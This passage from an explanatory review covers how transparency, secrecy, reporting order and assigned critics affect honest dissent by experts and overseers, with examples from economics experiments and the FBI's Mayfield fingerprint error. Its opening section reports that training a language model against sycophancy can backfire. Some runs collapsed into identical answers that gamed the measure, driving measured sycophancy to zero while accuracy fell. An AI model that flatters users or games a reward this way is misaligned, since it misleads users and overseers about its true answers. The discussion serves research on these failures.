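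Sycophancy still fell by 14 percentage points when Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions. This result does not fit the theory, because that reward does not depend on the answer. The researchers had told the model in its instructions that surprisingly common answers would earn more, and this alone may have changed its behaviour.

A score of zero for blind agreement may lead a person to try something else, but it doesn't change a model whose 64 responses are all identical, just as in majority-vote training. The model may even be rewarded as its responses become identical, because if its answers converge before its predictions do, the popular answer is more common than predicted and scores well. A developer also can't strengthen the incentive by making the rewards larger, as a principal can with people, because the training method divides the rewards by their spread.

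The proofs behind Qiu and colleagues' method assume either an expert that reasons correctly about probabilities and shares the participants' beliefs, or a large and varied pool of experts and participants. A single 135-million-parameter model fits neither description well, yet small experts did better than large ones. The experiment is good evidence that the scores can pick out better answers for training, but much weaker evidence that the trained model answers honestly because honesty is its best strategy.

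Even a perfect incentive to report honestly would reveal only what a model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if those beliefs were wrong, their reward would preserve the error. Two of their training runs collapsed into giving the same answer to every question, and measured sycophancy fell to zero because an answer that never varies cannot change under pressure. They noticed only because they had the correct answers and saw accuracy drop to about 50%.

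## Procedures that protect dissent

Scoring rules change what an overseer earns from a report. A principal can instead keep the pay the same and control who sees the report, or what the overseer sees before making it.

### Seeing the result or seeing the choice

In the model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), letting the people who judge an expert see the consequences of the expert's actions encourages the expert to use what they know. Letting them see the actions as well can lead the expert to ignore that knowledge.

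Suppose half of all investments are good and half of all fund managers are able. Able managers always recognise a good investment but can only guess about a bad one. Less able managers guess every time. Managers don't know which type they are and care only about seeming able.

If investors learn only whether the manager chose correctly, they raise their estimate of the chance that the manager is able from 0.50 to 0.60 after a correct choice and lower it to 0.33 after a wrong one. Managers therefore follow their signals and are right five times in eight. The table shows the estimates if investors also see the choice and assume that managers follow their signals.

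| Manager's choice | Investment was good | Investment was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Invests | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Declines | 0 | 0.50 |

Investing never looks worse than declining and sometimes looks better. Managers therefore invest regardless of what they see, and are right only half the time. Investors also stop learning which managers are able.

The problem arises because one choice looks much more like the work of an able manager than the other. If able managers could recognise at least three-quarters of bad investments, they would follow their signals even when investors could see their choices, and investors would learn more by watching. Prat also finds that making a choice visible does less harm when its consequence is likely to become known. This is a reason not to publish decisions before anyone can judge their results.

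Seeing the result can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it may push experts towards the answer most likely to be right, which isn't always the best one when some errors are worse than others. In the theory section's worked example, 60% of honest objections were mistaken, but they were still worth making because a wrong action was so harmful.

### Committees that close ranks

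Levy (2007) found in *Decision making in committees* that when outsiders see only a committee's joint decision, members lean further towards whatever the voting rule already favours. For example, if a reform needs a large majority, they vote against it more often. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, although secrecy can produce better decisions under the right voting rule.

Secrecy about the discussion can also make agreement valuable. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) considers a committee whose able members always see the truth, so two members who disagree cannot both be able. Outsiders see whether a project goes ahead but never learn whether that was the right decision. Suppose half of all members are able, and a two-person committee should approve a project only if both members have favourable evidence. Approval then implies that they agreed, which raises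 each member's estimated chance of being able to 0.60. Rejection lowers it to 0.45, because they may have disagreed. Members with conflicting evidence therefore have a reason to approve a project they expect to lose money, and to hide their disagreement afterwards.

A laboratory test gave this theory mixed support. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, found that evaluators rated committees more highly when they approved a project. But when the evidence conflicted, members whose pay depended on those ratings approved projects no more often than other members did. Evaluators also learned considerably more about members' ability when members could say how confident they were, although in theory such statements should have been uninformative when members cared about their ratings.

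### A second adviser whom the public cannot identify

*Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) studies a primary agent and an overseer who advise a principal in turn. Each knows their own ability and wants the public to think highly of it. The public eventually learns the right answer. Under transparency, it also learns who recommended what, while under secrecy it learns only the principal's decision. The principal hears both recommendations in either case.

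Suppose A and B are almost equally likely, and half of all advisers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. The primary agent reports honestly, so this first recommendation is right 75% of the time on average.

Under secrecy, the two advisers share the credit or blame for the decision, so the overseer wants it to be right. A less able overseer does best to repeat the primary agent's advice, which is usually better than their own signal. An able overseer objects whenever their signal differs. Since only able overseers object, the principal follows every objection, and the share of correct decisions is

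1/2 × 75% + 1/2 × 90% = 82.5%

Under transparency, an objection would prove that the overseer is able, so less able overseers would start objecting too. Bag and Sharma find that the overseer's advice then carries no information in this example, so the principal follows the primary agent and is right 75% of the time.

Bag and Sharma assume that advisers never choose at random. In the earlier model of overseers who know their own ability, the less able objected only some of the time, and the principal still learned from objections. Transparency may therefore do less damage than this example suggests. Even in their model, a public overseer can sometimes overturn advice against the initial favourite, if advisers are not too able on average. When the initial favourite is strong enough, secrecy brings no improvement.

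Keeping discussions secret from outsiders removes the incentive to impress them, but not the incentive to please the principal, who hears everything. It would not help an engineer whose boss designed the part under review and decides on promotions.

### Secrecy in the laboratory

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reports an experiment on transparency with 132 students. In each round, two voters decided whether a jar was red or blue, and an observer estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay depended entirely on these estimates. On average, one voter in four knew the colour, and the others had a signal that was right 55% of the time. The voters declared a colour to each other, chatted and then voted. The group chose blue unless both voted for red.

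| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The damage is clearest in pairs where one voter knew that the jar was red and the other had a signal for blue. These pairs never made a mistake when the observer saw only the decision. They were wrong 22.6% of the time when the observer saw their votes, and 44.8% when the observer also saw the discussion. A voter who declared blue and then switched to red would have revealed that they were poorly informed, so some stuck with blue.

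Publishing the votes alone caused almost as many errors as publishing everything, although in theory it should have done no harm, because voters could still confer in private and vote together. An organisation that publishes votes but keeps the discussion private may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Openness did reduce errors when the jar was blue, because stubborn voters rarely produced the two votes needed for red. It may therefore suit a principal who mainly fears abandoning the status quo by mistake. The students also did not have to work for their evidence, so the experiment could not show whether openness improves preparation, as seems to have happened after the Federal Reserve published its transcripts.

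Fear of blame affects how committee members vote, as does the wish to seem competent. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) found that public votes can improve a committee's decisions when this fear is weak, but secret votes are better when it is strong.

### Publishing conflicts of interest without names

Members of a drug advisory panel may have consulted for the manufacturer. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) ask how much the public should learn about such ties when every report carries its expert's name. In their model, experts file sealed reports, and an auditor then publishes either nothing about their ties, a list of who leans which way, or only the number who lean each way. When the truth eventually becomes known, outsiders revise their opinion of each expert's ability.

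If eight of ten experts call a drug safe, their verdict is less reassuring when eight of the ten have ties to the manufacturer than when only two do. In the model, outsiders who know how many experts have ties and what each expert reported learn as much about the drug as they would if they also knew which experts had the ties.

The three policies give experts different reasons to report evidence against their own leaning. In a large panel where almost nobody does so, the reputational gain is in the ratio

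full list : nothing : count only = 1 : 4 : 5

Publishing a full list of experts' ties gives those with ties an excuse to favour the sponsor, because outsiders expect them to and learn little about their ability from such a report. Publishing nothing removes the excuse. Publishing only the number of ties adds a further incentive to report evidence against one's leaning, because when one expert does so, outsiders revise their guesses about who on the panel has which tie. For some combinations of costs and career rewards, experts report such evidence only when the number is published.

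These results are theoretical, and the ratio applies only near the point where everyone follows their leaning. The count must stay secret until the experts have filed their reports, and it offers no anonymity if outsiders can already guess the ties from public affiliations. Even if both conditions are met, the sponsor can read each expert's named report, so an expert who depends on the sponsor's money still has a reason to agree with the sponsor.

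### Reporting before discussion

An overseer who has not heard the primary agent's verdict cannot copy it. In the theory section's worked example, hiding the verdict is enough to restore honest reporting. If the two report separately, both start with a belief in A of 0.60, which is within the range of 0.35 to 0.65 that allows it. The principal's net gain more than doubles without any change in pay.

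Separate reports prevent both cascades and reputational herding on the first verdict, but they do not stop experts from echoing what everyone believed at the start. If everyone initially gave A a probability of 0.70, both experts would report A whatever evidence they saw.

Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019) show in *Independent versus Collective Expertise* that it can then be better to let the experts confer privately and submit a joint report. Two signals for B would lower the belief in A from 0.70 to 0.40, so two experts who had each seen one could report B together, though neither would have done so alone. But conflicting signals cancel out and leave the experts at the initial belief, and they then prefer not to reveal that they disagreed.

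If *ρ* is the average chance that a signal is right, separate reports are informative up to an initial belief of *ρ*, and a joint report from two experts is informative up to

*ρ*²(2 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *ρ*²)

In the worked example, *ρ* is 0.65 and the second limit is about 0.74. The principal therefore learns more from separate reports when the initial belief is between 0.50 and 0.65, and more from a joint report when it is between 0.65 and 0.74. Neither kind of report is useful when the initial belief is above that limit.

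Separate reports are more valuable if the principal has a safe option, such as waiting, because the decision then depends on how likely the favoured answer is to be right. Conferring becomes more attractive as the number of experts grows, since their combined evidence can outweigh a stronger initial belief. But the model assumes that the experts are equally able and share the credit for a joint report. If one of them controls the others' promotions, the others can use a private meeting to find out what that person wants to hear.

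### Who speaks first

Committee members often have to speak in turn. Catonini and colleagues note that when experts are equally able, having them advise publicly in sequence is never better than having them report separately. Li (2010), in *Advice from Multiple Experts*, also found simultaneous advice more efficient than sequential advice in an example with two fully informed experts whose biases are private.

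If members must speak in turn and differ in ability, the best order depends on what everyone believes beforehand. Suppose that A and B are equally likely, that a senior member is right 80% of the time and a junior one 65%, and that neither knows whether they are better than their average. If the senior speaks first and says A, belief in A rises to 80%, and the junior agrees regardless of their own view. If the junior speaks first and says A, belief in A rises only to 65%, and the senior can still give an honest opinion.

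Now suppose everyone starts with a belief in A of 0.70. A junior who spoke first would say A regardless of their own judgment, so the senior should speak first. If the senior said B, belief in A would fall to 0.37, and the junior could then be honest too.

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration told its advisory committees to vote simultaneously instead of in turn, so that early votes would not influence later ones. For groups that vote aloud, *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) proposes a procedure that keeps the running count balanced, and reports that it almost eliminates conformity caused by social pressure. Neither procedure helps if members have already revealed their views in discussion.

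### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose database search produced 20 candidates. An FBI examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of the unit confirmed the match. The Spanish police told the FBI in April that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. About two weeks later, the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

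*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, found that the two prints were unusually similar and that the examiners had let details in Mayfield's print influence how they read unclear parts of the one from the bag. The people who checked the match also knew that a colleague had already made it. An international committee that reviewed the error for the FBI noted that the first examiner was a highly respected supervisor and that nobody expected the others to disagree.

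Fear of contradicting a senior colleague cannot be the whole explanation, however. A court-appointed outside examiner also confirmed the match, on the same day that the Spanish police named Daoud. This examiner had no FBI career to protect but knew the FBI's conclusion, and may have given reasonable weight to the agreement of three experienced people. The similarity of the prints could also have misled each examiner separately.

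Blind verification hides the first examiner's conclusion from the second. An experiment by Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, published in 2006, suggests why this matters. They gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had matched years earlier in real cases. The examiners did not recognise the pairs and were told that they were from the mistaken Mayfield match. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, and the hint was unusually strong.

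In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners who worked independently. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints and missed 7.5% of true matches. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed matches.

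Blind verification prevents the first examiner's verdict from influencing the second examiner, whether the second would have followed it out of respect for the evidence or fear for their career. It cannot stop two examiners from making the same mistake separately. It also fails if the request reveals the first verdict. If a laboratory sends only matches for checking, the second examiner knows what the first concluded, so the laboratory needs to include cases in which the first examiner found no match.

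### Paying people to take sides

A principal can also appoint critics to find evidence against a proposal. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that paying two people to argue opposite sides can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator to examine both.

Suppose a principal can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Looking for evidence in favour of A or B costs $100 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently for each side. The principal chooses a side only if all the evidence favours it, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Pay can depend only on the decision.

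A neutral investigator who earns a reward for any change from the status quo has a 40% chance of receiving it after searching one side. Searching the other side as well raises the chance only to 48%, because evidence for both sides would leave the status quo in place. The reward must be $1,250 to make the second search worthwhile, so the principal pays $600 on average. If two advocates each search one side instead, each has a 24% chance of earning a reward. About $417 is enough to motivate each of them, and the principal pays an average of $200 in total.

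When evidence conflicts, the neutral investigator would also gain by hiding one side of it. Advocates have reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, but their opponents are looking for it. *A Model Of Expertise* reaches a related conclusion about advisers who are already biased. If the first adviser is biased, consulting a second always helps when the two lean in opposite directions and never helps when they lean the same way.

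Paying an advocate to oppose removes the reward for agreement, but it makes the advocate's stated opinion worthless as evidence. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model are still useful because they produce information that the principal can verify. Paid opposition would work less well for a judgement that the principal cannot easily verify, such as whether a blurred fingerprint matches.

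### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Many groups ask a member to play devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view regardless of their own. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, found that groups that faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups that faced someone playing the role. In a related experiment in *Improving decision making by means of dissent* (2001), a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

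Assigning someone the role of critic protects them, since nobody can blame them for doing what the group asked. But it also gives listeners a reason to discount the objection, because the critic would have objected whatever the evidence. When a dissenter is sincere, listeners may take their willingness to risk being wrong or unpopular as a sign that they have seen something others have not.

Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought and what solutions they produced, not how many errors an overseer caught. They also compared a devil's advocate with a dissenter who was willing to speak, but in a group where everyone with doubts keeps quiet, an assigned critic may be the only person to object.
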